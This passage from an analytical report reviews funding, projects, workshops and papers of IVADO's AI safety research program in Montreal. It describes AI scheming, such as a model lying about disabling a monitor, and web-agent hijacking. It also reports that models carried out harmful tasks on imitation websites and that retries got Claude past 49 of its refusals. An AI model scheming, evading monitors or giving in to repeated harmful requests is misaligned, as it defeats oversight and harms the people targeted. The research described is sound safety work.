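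The list of professors that IVADO had on its website in December 2026 is shorter, with 26 names. Ten of them started in 2024 and none in 2023, so it evidently leaves out some of the earlier arrivals. (According to the list, one professor at HEC Montréal has been there "since 2056".)

Of the 26, David Krueger, who joined Université de Montréal in 2024, is the clearest example of a safety researcher. He has long worked on alignment and catastrophic risk. Under the middle definition, Ranwa Al Mallah and Lina Marsso of Polytechnique, who work on computer security and software verification, might also count. Many of the others work in fields far from safety, including a professor of arts education. Universities propose the candidates and an IVADO committee selects among them, so the cohort partly reflects what departments wanted to hire.

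Each professor receives up to C$300,000 to start a research group. For 48 people, that would total up to C$14.4 million, nearly half the combined budget of all ten clusters. One professor is 4% of the list, but a permanent post could matter more to safety research than its share of the start-up money suggests, because a professor may supervise students for decades after the grant ends.

### Fellowships and small grants

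IVADO has funded 33 postdoctoral fellows in three rounds of 11. The fellowships last two years, except for two in the first round that IVADO topped up for one year. Obvia (2024), a Quebec research network on the social effects of AI, chose those two fellows for work on citizen deliberation and sustainable food. Under the 2025 terms, a fellow receives C$100,000 a year, of which IVADO pays C$80,000 and the supervisor pays the rest. The call for that round opened in October 2024, when the safety cluster already existed. It listed fields in which IVADO particularly wanted applications, from optimization to Indigenous engagement, but not safety. Applicants could also propose other subjects.

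One of the 11 fellows that IVADO (2026) announced in June 2026, Tommaso Tosato, works directly on safety. He is building tests for dishonesty in AI agents and comparing ways to prevent it. The middle definition adds Patrik Reizinger, who studies how language models behave in unfamiliar conditions, and Rashid Ahmad Mushkani, who is designing an index of how well cities' AI systems represent diverse public values. A search for the word "safety" would find Jiyao Wang's project, in which trucks warn the cars behind them of hazards their drivers can't see, but that project is about road safety and uses AI to prevent harm that AI didn't cause.

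IVADO also makes small grants for exploratory projects. IVADO (2025) listed ten, worth C$954,300 in total. Two of them, which received C$100,000 each, concern harmful behavior or misuse. Reihaneh Rabbany of McGill, a member of the safety cluster, is simulating online communities to test defenses against manipulation by AI. Guillaume Dumas of Université de Montréal is examining whether chatbots' apparent personalities stay stable enough for uses such as mental health support.

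A third project promises to "align" language models with human thought, using data on psychedelic drugs. It uses the word in yet another sense within R³AI, since it aims to make models reason more like people, which is different from making them do what people intend.

The following year, IVADO (2026) announced seven projects worth C$749,337, none of them about AI safety. Christopher Pal, who co-leads the safety cluster, leads one of them, on searching old films. A count based on researchers' names would have wrongly classed it as safety research.

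Two other channels add little to safety research. A joint call with France provided C$3.29 million for ten projects on generative AI and on the security and safety of "embedded" AI (AI built into devices). According to IVADO's *Canada-France partnership to support research on artificial intelligence* (2025), the consortium adds C$20,000 a year for three years to five of the projects. Judging by their titles, one of these, on testing generative AI in real-world settings, meets the middle definition and none meets the narrow one. IVADO also set up six research chairs with Quebec's research funding agency. HEC Montréal's *IVADO announces the creation of six new research chairs in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes two on ethics and governance and none on safety.

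In the table below, an award is narrow if its main aim is AI safety, including preventing misuse. The middle column includes the narrow awards.

| Channel | Awards examined | Narrow | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors on the December 2026 list | 26 | 1 | 3 |
| Postdoctoral fellows, 2026 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| Exploratory projects announced in April 2025 and June 2026 | 17 | 2 | 2 |
| Canada–France supplements | 5 | 0 | 1 |
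| Research chairs | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 65 | 4 (6%) | 11 (17%) |

This is a count of awards, not people. Dumas has both an exploratory project and a chair, and Tosato is a co-investigator on Dumas's project. Other readers would sort some of the awards differently, and with so few narrow awards, moving two would change the percentage by half.

The four awards that meet the narrow definition come to at most C$660,000: C$300,000 for the professor, C$160,000 for the fellow (assuming IVADO pays the same portion as in 2025) and C$200,000 for the two projects. With the safety cluster's equal share, the total is at most C$3.66 million, or 2.9% of the grant. Under the middle definition, the awards with known amounts add about C$1.6 million, which brings the total to between C$9.1 million and C$13.6 million, or 7% to 11% of the grant. Both totals will rise if IVADO makes more such awards before 2030,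 and they exclude any safety work by the 2024 and 2025 fellows.

### Comparison with the Canadian AI Safety Institute

The federal government funds AI safety separately, and in 2024 it set aside C$50 million over five years for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The institute's research has two branches. The National Research Council leads projects on the government's own priorities, and CIFAR runs a program for researchers elsewhere, according to CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024).

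R³AI's narrow total averages about C$520,000 a year over seven years, or about 5% of the institute's average annual budget. The middle total averages C$1.3 million to C$1.9 million a year, or 13% to 19% of that budget. The gap is smaller for research grants alone, because the institute's budget must also pay for work within government.

CIFAR's awards are easier to compare with IVADO's. The first ten projects received C$100,000 each (The Canadian Press, *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*, infonews.ca, June 2025). That round cost C$1 million, more than two years of the safety cluster's equal share. In July 2025 the Canadian government promised another C$1 million, through CIFAR, to an alignment research fund led by the British government's AI Security Institute (Government of Canada, 2025). Brooks (2026) reported in *CIFAR commits $1M to global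 AI safety initiative* that four Canadian projects would each receive C$165,000 for a year, along with computing resources. By then CIFAR's safety program had 16 projects.

CIFAR also defines safety broadly. Its first ten projects included work on foreign interference, private information in training data and automated chemistry laboratories, and a later round covers Indigenous data sovereignty and the certification of AI for professional roles. The middle count is therefore the fairer comparison with CIFAR's program. R³AI is a modest but real source of money for safety research in Canada on that count, but a minor one on the narrow count, since the program also has to fund research on forests, hospitals and freight.

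The two programs also fund some of the same people. Bengio leads one of CIFAR's first ten projects, on the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions, and the safety cluster's plan for 2024 included similar questions. Jean-François Godbout, a member of IVADO's governance cluster and a co-investigator on Rabbany's project, has a CIFAR grant for work on reliable information and public understanding of AI. Catherine Régis co-directs CIFAR's safety program, belongs to IVADO's health cluster and supervises Mushkani. Adding up the two programs' researchers would therefore count some people twice, and crediting either program with everything these people publish would overstate its output.

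### What the budgets leave out

The C$3 million leaves out the time professors spend on safety research, because their universities pay their salaries. This is probably the largest omission. Suppose the safety cluster's 15 members each spent a fifth of their time on safety research, and that a professor costs a university C$200,000 a year with benefits. Their time would be worth C$600,000 a year, more than the cluster's equal share of the budget. Both assumptions are invented, but even half that amount would change the estimate of how much money reaches safety research.

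Fellowships have a similar gap. A supervisor's C$20,000 a year may come from another grant, and students on a cluster project may have their own scholarships. Mila or a company may supply computing time. IVADO's rules for the second phase make the accounts even harder to separate. In its answers to applicants, IVADO confirms that a researcher who leads one cluster can be paid as a co-investigator in others.

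The estimates above can also overstate spending on safety research. They include money that a cluster can spend on travel, meetings and a share of an administrator's salary, as well as money that a team hasn't spent. In the second phase, IVADO will hold back a cluster's next payment if the team has used less than 70% of the previous year's budget, which suggests that slow spending is a practical concern.

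## Plan, projects and workshops of the AI safety and alignment cluster

The safety cluster has an estimated C$430,000 a year for twelve projects, which range from measuring bias in chatbots to checking reports that AI models hide their aims. According to the cluster's IVADO web page, *Accelerating Safe AI*, companies release large language models (LLMs) far faster than researchers can study their safety. The cluster wants to speed up that research so that AI agents will be "safe and reliable".

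Yoshua Bengio, Christopher Pal and Dhanya Sridhar, who works on causal models at Université de Montréal, have led the cluster since March 2024. Their colleagues in the cluster are Aaron Courville and Gauthier Gidel at the same university; Nora Boulahia-Cuppens, Sarath Chandar and Foutse Khomh at Polytechnique Montréal; Audrey Durand, Christian Gagné and Pascal Germain at Université Laval; Reihaneh Rabbany, Siamak Ravanbakhsh and Siva Reddy at McGill; and Tegan Maharaj at HEC Montréal.

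IVADO lists only technical expertise for the cluster, including language models, game theory and computer security. Yet the cluster also expects to play a key role in advising the government on AI safety and future regulation. Its members could explain to officials how an agent fails, but they would probably need the governance cluster's help to turn that into a workable rule.

### The October 2024 plan

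The slides IVADO showed at its October 2024 forum divide the cluster's work into four axes with eleven narrower aims. The text is mostly questions, so it is a better guide to the researchers' thinking than the later web page.

**Biases and unsafe behavior.** The cluster asked whether current alignment methods make a model's answers too uniform. It gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the chatbot toward answers with a high predicted reward. In the standard version, a penalty of strength β keeps the chatbot close to its earlier behavior. The ideal result of this training is a chatbot that gives answer y with probability

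π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is the probability before training and r(y) is the reward. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the chatbot used to give each half the time. The reward model will put the difference in reward at ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If β is 0.1, A becomes about 58 times as likely as B, and the chatbot gives it 98% of the time. The 40% of people who prefer B will hardly ever see it.

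The same axis covers web agents, which use websites on a person's behalf and which attackers may try to hijack. The cluster asked whether a system could estimate the risk that a query would make it misbehave, and reject the query if the risk was high. This is difficult when attacks are rare. If 100 of 100,000 queries are attacks, a detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless queries would reject 95 attacks and 1,998 harmless queries, so only about one rejected query in 22 would be an attack. The cluster also asked about training systems against opponents, which is a good question because attackers can study the detector and adapt. The axis's remaining aim concerns agents that meet unfamiliar conditions in the physical world.

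**Explanations of black-box systems.** The cluster asked when an LLM's account of itself can be trusted, and considered training a second network to check whether the first one's explanations are consistent. Consistency would help, but it wouldn't prove the explanations true. For example, a model could reject loan applicants because of their postal codes but always give low income as the reason. If poorer applicants mostly lived in the same areas, its explanations would look consistent. A researcher could test them by changing the postal code but not the income, and seeing whether the decision changed. The cluster also planned to look for explanations in the network's internal activity. It also wanted to learn from OpenAI's o1, which had been released three weeks earlier and works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

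**Symbolic world models.** Here the cluster hoped to build systems that express their understanding of the world in compact, readable statements and keep several possible explanations in mind. In a simple version, the probability of an explanation h after seeing data D is

P(h | D) ∝ P(D | h) · 2^(−L(h))

where L(h) is the length of the explanation in bits, so shorter explanations start with an advantage. Suppose an office agent has watched staff delete ten files, all of them old drafts. "Staff delete drafts" takes 10 bits to state and "staff delete files more than a month old" takes 12. Both fit the data perfectly, so the agent gives the shorter one a probability of 80% and the other 20%. Now it finds a draft from yesterday. An agent that kept only the best explanation would delete the file. One that kept both would see a 20% chance of destroying something that staff want, and could ask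 first.

Real systems have far too many possible explanations to list. The cluster therefore asked whether GFlowNets, which the molecules cluster also planned to use, could sample the more likely ones. It also hoped to reduce computation by exploiting symmetries. For instance, if an explanation contains five hidden variables with interchangeable labels, its 120 possible labelings are equivalent, and a system needs to consider only one.

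The cluster planned to put LLM agents into negotiations and see whether they exploited or manipulated each other. Game theory illustrates the underlying problem with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and its partner nothing. Defecting earns more whatever the other agent does, so two agents that each learn only from their own reward tend to end up with 1 point apiece. In "opponent shaping", one of the cluster's proposed remedies, an agent takes into account how its moves affect what the other agent learns. If the game repeats and the agent answers defection with defection and cooperation with cooperation, the other may learn that cooperating earns more over time. Sridhar's part was to study whether agents that understand causes would be less prone to bad behavior that interaction reinforces.

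### What changed by 2026

By July 2026, the cluster had merged its second and third axes into one on interpretability, with symbolic models as an example of systems designed to be understandable. The other two axes kept their titles. The goal of learning "world models" no longer appeared in the headings, and the 2024 questions, including those about GFlowNets and simulated driving, were also gone. These omissions don't mean that the cluster gave up the work, since the slides were for researchers who might join, the web page is for the public, and two of the listed projects continue the symbolic axis.

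| Project in 2026 | Leaders | Axis in the 2024 plan | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating LLM biases | Gidel, Courville | Unsafe behavior | Present harm |
| Vulnerabilities in web agents | Gidel, Courville, Pal, Reddy | Unsafe behavior | Misuse by others |
| Robust autonomous agents | Courville, Pal | Unsafe behavior | Present harm |
| Faithfulness of LLM self-explanations | Chandar, Khomh, Pal | Explanations | Any of the three |
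| Visualizing explainability tools | Boulahia-Cuppens | Explanations | Any of the three |
| Generative models for symbolic models | Gagné, Sridhar, Bengio | Symbolic models | Any of the three |
| Efficient posterior inference | Ravanbakhsh, Bengio | Symbolic models | Any of the three |
| Robust multi-agent learning | Durand, Sridhar, Courville | Several agents | Present harm or loss of control |
| Transparent instruments in "data sensification" | Maharaj | None | Any of the three |
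| Statistical guarantees for interpretable LLM reasoning | Germain | None | Any of the three |
| AI "scheming" replication | Krueger | None | Loss of control |
| Graph-based reasoning for safer AI | Rabbany | None | Unclear |

*Axes and harms inferred from the project titles and the 2024 plan.*

The last four projects have no direct counterpart in the 2024 plan, and each has a single leader. All 15 members have a project, and David Krueger leads one although IVADO doesn't list him as a member. Bengio's role seems to have shrunk. His initials were beside six of the eleven aims in 2024, but he co-leads only two of the twelve projects, and other people now lead the work on biases, self-explanations and visualization. The initials may only have been there to show the audience whom to contact, but the change is consistent with his move to an advisory role in March 2025.

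Only four projects are clearly about one particular kind of harm. Half the projects are on interpretability, which could expose a biased decision, a hijacked agent or a system with the wrong goal. The web-agent project clearly covers misuse by attackers who turn someone else's agent against its user. Its title doesn't make clear whether it also covers criminals who give harmful tasks to their own agents, and no other title mentions that problem.

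### Replicating studies of "scheming"

The clearest addition concerns loss of control. An AI system schemes if it secretly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend, for example by behaving well in tests so that they release it. Some researchers have reported such behavior in experiments, but others question what the experiments show.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes human language. They argued that the ape researchers saw human traits in animals too readily and relied too heavily on anecdotes, and that scheming researchers risk the same mistakes. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) reports further criticisms, some from people who ran the experiments. The test situations are often unrealistic, many studies have no hypothesis, and a prompt may push a model into playing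 an evil AI. As a result, a study may show that a model can scheme without showing that it tends to. *Scheming in the wild* still treats the findings as a real cause for concern.

A replication can separate the two. Suppose a study reports that a model lied about switching off a monitoring program in 6 of 50 runs (12%) after being told to achieve its goal at all costs. A second team repeats the test 500 times with the same wording and counts 55 lies (11%). Without the instruction, it counts 3 lies in 500 runs (0.6%). The original result was real, but it mostly reflected how the model behaves under pressure. The 0.6% rate might still matter if companies ran the model millions of times a day.

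IVADO doesn't name the studies that Krueger is replicating. According to his Mila profile, his research focuses on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI, so skeptics could hardly accuse him of playing down the danger if he failed to reproduce a well-known result. If he succeeded, they would want to see the prompts and every run, as they should with any replication.

### Short-term harms and catastrophic risk

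IVADO warns on the cluster's page of a growing risk of catastrophic harm and of future agents that "deceive and manipulate humans", and says signs of this behavior are already emerging. The first research axis listed there, however, focuses on "short-term harms".

There are good reasons for that focus. People already use biased models and agents that attackers can hijack. Researchers can also measure progress on these problems by testing whether attacks on a web agent work, while they can't run repeated trials of a catastrophe. An agent that takes orders from a malicious web page is, in a small way, out of its user's control, so a defense against this could also be useful for stronger systems. The cluster also can't afford to train very powerful models to study them.

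The main argument against starting with present failures is that success with them may not carry over to the worst ones. A model that hides its aims may pass tests that catch a model that makes mistakes. Companies also have commercial reasons to fix agents that leak customers' passwords. And agents have become much more capable since the cluster wrote its plan in 2024, which leaves less time to finish short-term work before turning to the rest.

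On balance, the choice is reasonable for a small group, mostly because "short-term" describes only one axis and the interpretability work could help with both kinds of harm. Whether it does depends on how the researchers test their tools. If they test a method for checking explanations only on models with no incentive to conceal anything, good results would be weak evidence that it works on a deceptive model.

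### Why the project list is not enough

The list shows which subjects had someone in charge in mid-2026. It gives no start dates, budgets, methods or results, so readers can't tell a finished study from one that never started. "Graph-based reasoning for safer AI systems" could mean mapping networks of fake accounts or checking the logic of a chatbot's answer.

Publications can settle most of this. A paper describes what its authors tested, on which models and with what result, and other teams can try to repeat the tests. Its funding statement matters too, because researchers may have more than one grant. Gidel, for example, won a separate CIFAR grant for research on how well LLMs resist attacks (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). But papers give an incomplete picture, because researchers are less likely to write up a defense that didn't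 work.

From 2027, IVADO will require clusters to report milestones, difficulties and changes of plan after each of the first two years, and results at the end. Those reports would provide much of the missing information if IVADO published them. The next safety team may be smaller, since IVADO suggests four to eight members per cluster and the current team has 15.

### The Berkeley workshop on superintelligent models

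The cluster's members address catastrophic risk more directly at meetings than in their listed projects. From April 14 to 18, 2025, IVADO and the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing, a research center in Berkeley, California, held a workshop on how to keep LLMs safe if they become far more capable than people. Bengio and Reddy organized it with Sasha Rush of Cornell University and Umesh Vazirani of the Simons Institute. The program in IVADO's *Safety-Guaranteed LLMs* describes the workshop's approach as "futuristic". Cluster members gave six of the 23 talks, and speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute also took part. IVADO paid for 32 professors and students from across Canada to attend.

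One of the main topics was whether to build AI that seeks rewards or AI that only estimates probabilities. Bengio argued for the second in a public lecture. IVADO's *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* announced the lecture as an account of how current training methods create these risks. He made the case again in Montreal that October. Tur's (2025) *Remarks from IVADO's First Workshop on Improving the Capabilities and Safety* summarizes his proposal for a "Scientist AI" that would model the world without having goals. It could estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm, and people could block any action whose probability of harm is above a chosen limit.

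The proposal is attractive because a system with no goals has no reason to deceive anyone. But researchers would still have to show that training a very accurate predictor doesn't produce hidden goals. Anyone could also turn the predictor into an agent by asking it which action would best achieve some aim and then carrying out that action automatically, so the proposal needs rules about use as well as a safe design.

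Other speakers accepted that companies will build agents and looked for ways to control them. Ethan Perez of Anthropic spoke about monitoring AI systems that developers don't trust. Boaz Barak of Harvard and OpenAI spoke about improving safety by using extra computation when a model answers. Gidel and Reddy discussed attacks that get around a model's safeguards. IVADO's *Ensuring the Future of Safe AI* (2025), a summary of participants' impressions, describes such attacks as no longer speculative.

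The word "guaranteed" in the workshop's title was more a hope than a description. Geoffrey Irving of the AI Security Institute asked in his talk whether guarantees are possible even in the limit. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at Berkeley, considered what cryptography could contribute. Cryptographers prove that a system is secure under stated assumptions, and for AI the assumptions are the hard part. A proof that an agent never sends out private data would be worth little if it covered emails but not messages hidden in a public post.

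Protesters interrupted one talk to demand a complete stop to AI development. IVADO took this as a sign of rising public anxiety, although a single protest can't show a trend.

### The 2025 semester on autonomous agents

The next series of events was closer to the cluster's plan. IVADO (2025) announced a semester on how to build autonomous agents that can work without constant supervision, and how to make them reliable and safe. Bengio, Pal and Reddy sat on its scientific committee with four researchers from other institutions, including Dawn Song of Berkeley. The semester included a training course in August and workshops in October and November.

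IVADO's *1er atelier : Évaluer et améliorer les capacités et la sécurité des agents* presents the October workshop as a way to bring together people who make agents more capable and people who make them safer. Judging by the program, more of the workshop was about capability. Only seven of the 21 talks had safety, risk, control or guardrails in their titles, and one of the others was called "The Path to Superhuman Computer Use".

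Several safety speakers favored protections outside the model. Bo Li of the University of Illinois described smaller agents that enforce safety policies on a main agent. Andrea Bajcsy of Carnegie Mellon University wanted guardrails that help an agent recover from a dangerous situation as well as refuse to enter it. Song argued that memory and tool use give attackers new ways in, and called for standard tests that other researchers can reproduce. A company can add an external guardrail without retraining the model, but the guardrail can stop only what it recognizes and also needs protection from attack.

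Tur, an undergraduate researcher at McGill, concluded that capability and safety "are no longer separable", which is true of some problems but not all. Bengio's proposal at the same workshop depends on separating the ability to predict from the drive to act, and a team can add a guardrail to an agent without making it more capable.

In November the speakers turned to what happens when people use agents. Zambrano (2026), in *When AI Becomes Agentic*, reported that Peter Henderson of Princeton University drew on legal theory to ask how to write rules without loopholes for agents to exploit. This matters for the cluster's 2024 question about recognizing when a model is about to break a safety rule, because a system can't estimate the risk of breaking a rule whose meaning is unclear. Max Bartolo of Google DeepMind pointed out that people often prefer a wrong answer if they like its format, so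 training on their preferences can reward format over correctness.

Three cluster members spoke on the last day. Courville presented AdAlign, a method for training agents to cooperate. Reddy argued that training on example answers shapes a model's values more than later training on people's preferences does. Gidel discussed cooperation and collusion together, which makes sense because two sellers' agents that learn to keep prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense. The cluster's goal of "prosocial" agents therefore has to account for effects on people outside the game, and a high joint score doesn't by itself show that the agents are safe.

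Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech challenged the Berkeley workshop's priorities with a talk titled "Human Extinction is Not the Worst that Could Happen". She focused on privacy, accountability and disinformation. Her inclusion shows that IVADO's safety events also included people concerned with risks other than superintelligence.

The papers that Tur and Zambrano mention, such as Li's ShieldAgent and Courville's AdAlign, are work that speakers brought to Montreal, so they are not evidence that the workshops produced new research. Papers from new collaborations would take longer to appear, and collaborators may not mention in them where they met.

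### Events in 2026

IVADO's two thematic semesters in 2026 covered subjects related to the cluster's work. IVADO's *Thematic programs* lists one on the statistical foundations of AI, from May to August. According to IVADO, that semester's June workshop on uncertainty covered facts invented by chatbots and methods for estimating how much to trust a neural network. These topics are close to the cluster's interest in systems that track several possible explanations at once, though the organizers presented them as statistics.

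The other semester was on AI governance. IVADO scheduled workshops in Montreal in August and September and in Quebec City in October, on the scale and scope of regulation, the needs of particular sectors and the use of AI to promote certain values. From 2027, every funded cluster must link its projects to the thematic semesters, so the next safety team will have a formal role in the semesters whatever their subject.

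## Experiments on unsafe behavior by AI agents

Three papers by members of the safety cluster report tests of behavior that the cluster's project list mentions without detail. In the first, two of five language models carried out about a quarter of the harmful tasks that researchers gave them on imitation websites. The other two papers study agents that bargain or compete with each other. Agents trained only on their own rewards learned greedy strategies and earned less as a result. A training method developed in Montreal prevented this in most runs.

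None of the papers lists IVADO, R³AI or CFREF as a funder. IVADO requires any publication from a project it even partly supports to include a standard acknowledgment of both IVADO and CFREF, the federal fund, so the omission is evidence against direct funding. It isn't proof, because authors sometimes forget acknowledgments, and one of the papers has none. The papers show what the program's researchers study, but R³AI may not have paid for any of it.

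### Harmful tasks on imitation websites

*SafeArena* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025) tests whether web agents will help users who want to do harm. The agents work on realistic imitations of a discussion forum, an online shop, a code-sharing platform and a shop's management system. There are 250 harmful tasks, 50 each on bias, cybercrime, harassment, illegal activity and misinformation, and each is paired with a harmless task that takes similar steps. In one pair, the agent is asked to use a shop's contact form either to blackmail the owner or to thank them for a discount. People wrote 150 of the harmful tasks, and GPT-4o mini drafted the other 100, all of which the researchers checked.

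The pairs are useful because an agent that fails at everything would otherwise look safe. The completion rate is the share of tasks that an agent carries out, according to a program that checks its answer, the last page it visited or the text it left on the site. The refusal rate is the share of harmful tasks that the agent declines, at once or partway through. For harmful tasks, the two rates don't add up to 100% because an agent can also try and fail.

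GPT-4o completed 22.8% of the harmful tasks and 34.4% of the safe ones. Alibaba's Qwen2-VL completed 26.0% of the harmful tasks. That is eight more than GPT-4o out of 250, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The paper's headline figure for GPT-4o is higher, at 34.7%. It comes from a second method, in which GPT-4o itself graded each attempt from its record. The paper gives this as a share of 250 tasks, but no whole number out of 250 comes to 34.7%, while 52 out of 150 does. The other grades also fit a total of 150. GPT-4o probably graded only the tasks that people wrote, which would make the two figures not directly comparable.

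| Model | Refusal rate | Normalized safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.0% | 55.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.4% | 31.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30.0% | 35.7 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 11.4% | 34.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.7% | 21.5 |

The refusal rates are more worrying than the completion rates. Qwen2-VL refused almost nothing. Human graders found that it tried and failed at 77.1% of the harmful tasks and completed 22.2%, so its lack of skill was the main limit on the harm. That protection disappears as models improve. The percentages are out of date, because the five models date from 2024 and the agents of late 2026 are far more capable. But the reasoning still holds, and the refusal rate is the first thing to measure in a current agent.

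The normalized safety score was meant to separate willingness to do harm from skill. It is the percentage of harmful tasks that the agent did not complete, counting only those whose safe version it did complete. An agent that completed 100 safe tasks and the harmful versions of 40 of them would score 60. But the separation is incomplete, because a failed attempt at a harmful task counts the same as a refusal. This probably explains why Llama scored higher than GPT-4o even though it refused about a third as often.

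Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on both measures. (One of the paper's advisors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, but the benchmark is public, so other teams can check the ranking.) However, a person who retried 49 tasks that it had refused got it to carry out all of them, in an average of 1.26 attempts. The refusal rate therefore applies mainly to users who ask once and give up.

Tur and colleagues acknowledge that every harmful task states its purpose openly, so a separate filter might catch it before it reaches the agent. They suggest harder cases for future tests, such as an order to delete all of one user's posts, which could be either reasonable moderation or an attack on that user. The existing harmful tasks also vary widely in seriousness, from asking for the price range of psychedelics in a shop to blackmail.

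The project on the safety cluster's list closest to *SafeArena* is "Vulnerabilities in web agents", which Siva Reddy, the paper's senior author, co-leads. The match is only partial, because in 2024 the cluster planned to study attackers who exploit other people's agents, whereas *SafeArena* is about people who misuse their own. The acknowledgments credit federal scholarships, a federal research grant, a CIFAR chair and grants from Mila. The paper also appeared five months after the cluster presented its plan, so the work may well have started earlier.

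### The machine-learning cluster's agent projects

Agents can also do harm when every user is honest, if each pursues its own user's interests at the others' expense. This is a central concern of the machine-learning cluster, led by Aaron Courville, Gauthier Gidel and Doina Precup of McGill. IVADO's *Machine Learning* describes a future internet populated by AI agents and roads filled with autonomous vehicles. The cluster wants agents that can avoid exploitation and find "pro-social solutions".

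Judging by their titles, three of its seven projects for 2024–25 were about several agents or models working together. Courville, Gidel, Reddy and Christopher Pal, who also belong to the safety cluster, led one of these, on communication and negotiation among web agents. Courville and Pal also led a project on agents in the real world, a subject close to their safety project on robust autonomous agents. Other projects dealt with robots and with changes in medical images over time.

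All eleven projects for 2025–26 concern interaction, either among agents or between agents and people. Audrey Durand and Gidel are studying whether explanations can lead agents to cooperate. Aditya Mahajan of McGill is working on games in which teammates and adversaries are hidden. Another project, on air traffic and energy control, aims to keep goals in strict order of priority, so that a system could never, for example, accept a higher risk of collision to save fuel.

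The project closest to alignment in the strict sense is from the earlier year. It was about what to do when designers specify a task badly, as when a hospital agent shortens a waiting list by closing patients' files. The newer projects are more consistently about interaction, but not all of them are safety research. A company that only wanted its agents to coordinate better might fund several of these projects.

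### Why agents trained separately can both lose

The prisoner's dilemma shows how two agents can harm each other even when neither is faulty. In each cell below, the first number is the agent's reward and the second is the other agent's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat actions that earned more than it expected. The method treats the other agent as a fixed part of the surroundings. Suppose the other agent cooperates with probability q, whatever happened before. The average rewards are

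cooperate: 3q

defect: 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q

Defecting earns 1 + q more than cooperating, which is positive for every possible q, so training always pushes toward defection. If both agents start by cooperating half the time, each earns an average of 2.25 points a round. At that stage, an agent that defects instead of cooperating gains 1.5 points and the other loses 3.5, but that loss doesn't affect the first agent's training. Both drift toward constant defection and end up with 1 point a round.

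If the game repeats, agents can reward and punish each other. Suppose there is a 90% chance of another round after each one, so a game lasts ten rounds on average. An agent playing tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other agent's previous move.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's average total | Second agent's average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | Always defects | 10 | 10 |
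| Always defects | Always cooperates | 50 | 0 |
| Always defects | Tit-for-tat | 14 | 9 |
| Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 |

Against tit-for-tat, constant defection earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 14. Constant cooperation earns 30, and alternating between the two earns about 26. A selfish agent facing tit-for-tat should therefore cooperate.

Separately trained agents seldom learn to return favors. Doing so helps an agent only if the other agent responds to favors, and early in training it doesn't. By the time one agent could learn to respond, both may have settled into defection.

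### How advantage alignment changes what an agent learns

Opponent shaping, in which an agent takes into account what other agents learn from its moves, dates from 2018. The original version simulated the other agent's next learning step. The computation this requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models.

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a cheaper way. Courville and Gidel are among the co-authors. The method uses each agent's "advantage", which measures how much better an action turned out than the agent could have expected on average in that situation. Let A be the agent's own advantage and B the other agent's. In round t, training gives the agent's action the credit

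A_t + βγ · B_t · Σ γ^(t−k) A_k

where the sum covers all earlier rounds k. The discount γ, which is below 1, gives recent rounds more weight, and β sets the strength of the whole added term. If β is 0, only A_t is left, and the method is ordinary reinforcement learning.

The added term uses the other agent's interests to influence its behavior. Suppose the other agent helped the first, so the first agent's recent advantages are positive. If the first agent now does something that benefits the other, it rewards the earlier help, and an agent that learns from its rewards will then help more often. If the other agent did harm instead, the first agent can withhold the benefit so that the harm leaves the other agent no better off.

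In numbers, let β be 1 and γ be 0.9, and consider only one earlier round. Cooperating now would cost the agent 1 point of advantage and give the other 3. If the last round was good for the agent, with an advantage of 2, the credit for cooperating is

−1 + 0.9 × 3 × (0.9 × 2) = 3.86

and training makes cooperation more likely. If the last round was bad, with an advantage of −2, the credit is −5.86 and training makes cooperation less likely. Ordinary training would give −1 in both cases and discourage cooperation regardless of what the other agent had done.

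Duque and colleagues tested the method on small neural networks. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned something close to tit-for-tat. In a harder game, seven agents picked apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. The new method scored 1.63 and the best competing methods scored 0.94, on a scale where random play scores 0. The researchers used the best of ten training runs for this comparison, so the scores don't reflect a typical run.

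The paper also proves that the added term has no effect on agents already in a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. Duque and colleagues present this as a sign of stability, but it is also a limitation. Constant defection by both agents is a Nash equilibrium, so the method has to influence agents before they settle into it.

The paper came out in June 2024, before the clusters had presented their plans, and acknowledges funding from Courville's CIFAR chair and Canada Research Chair. R³AI thus took up a line of research that already had other funding.

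### Trials with language models

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning pushes language models toward selfish play, as it does small networks, even though language models learn human social norms from their earlier training. The team, which included Courville, trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. It called the two moves in the prisoner's dilemma A and B so that the models would not recognize the game. All the models did better than constant defection at first, but they drifted toward it with training. They also became greedy in two bargaining games.

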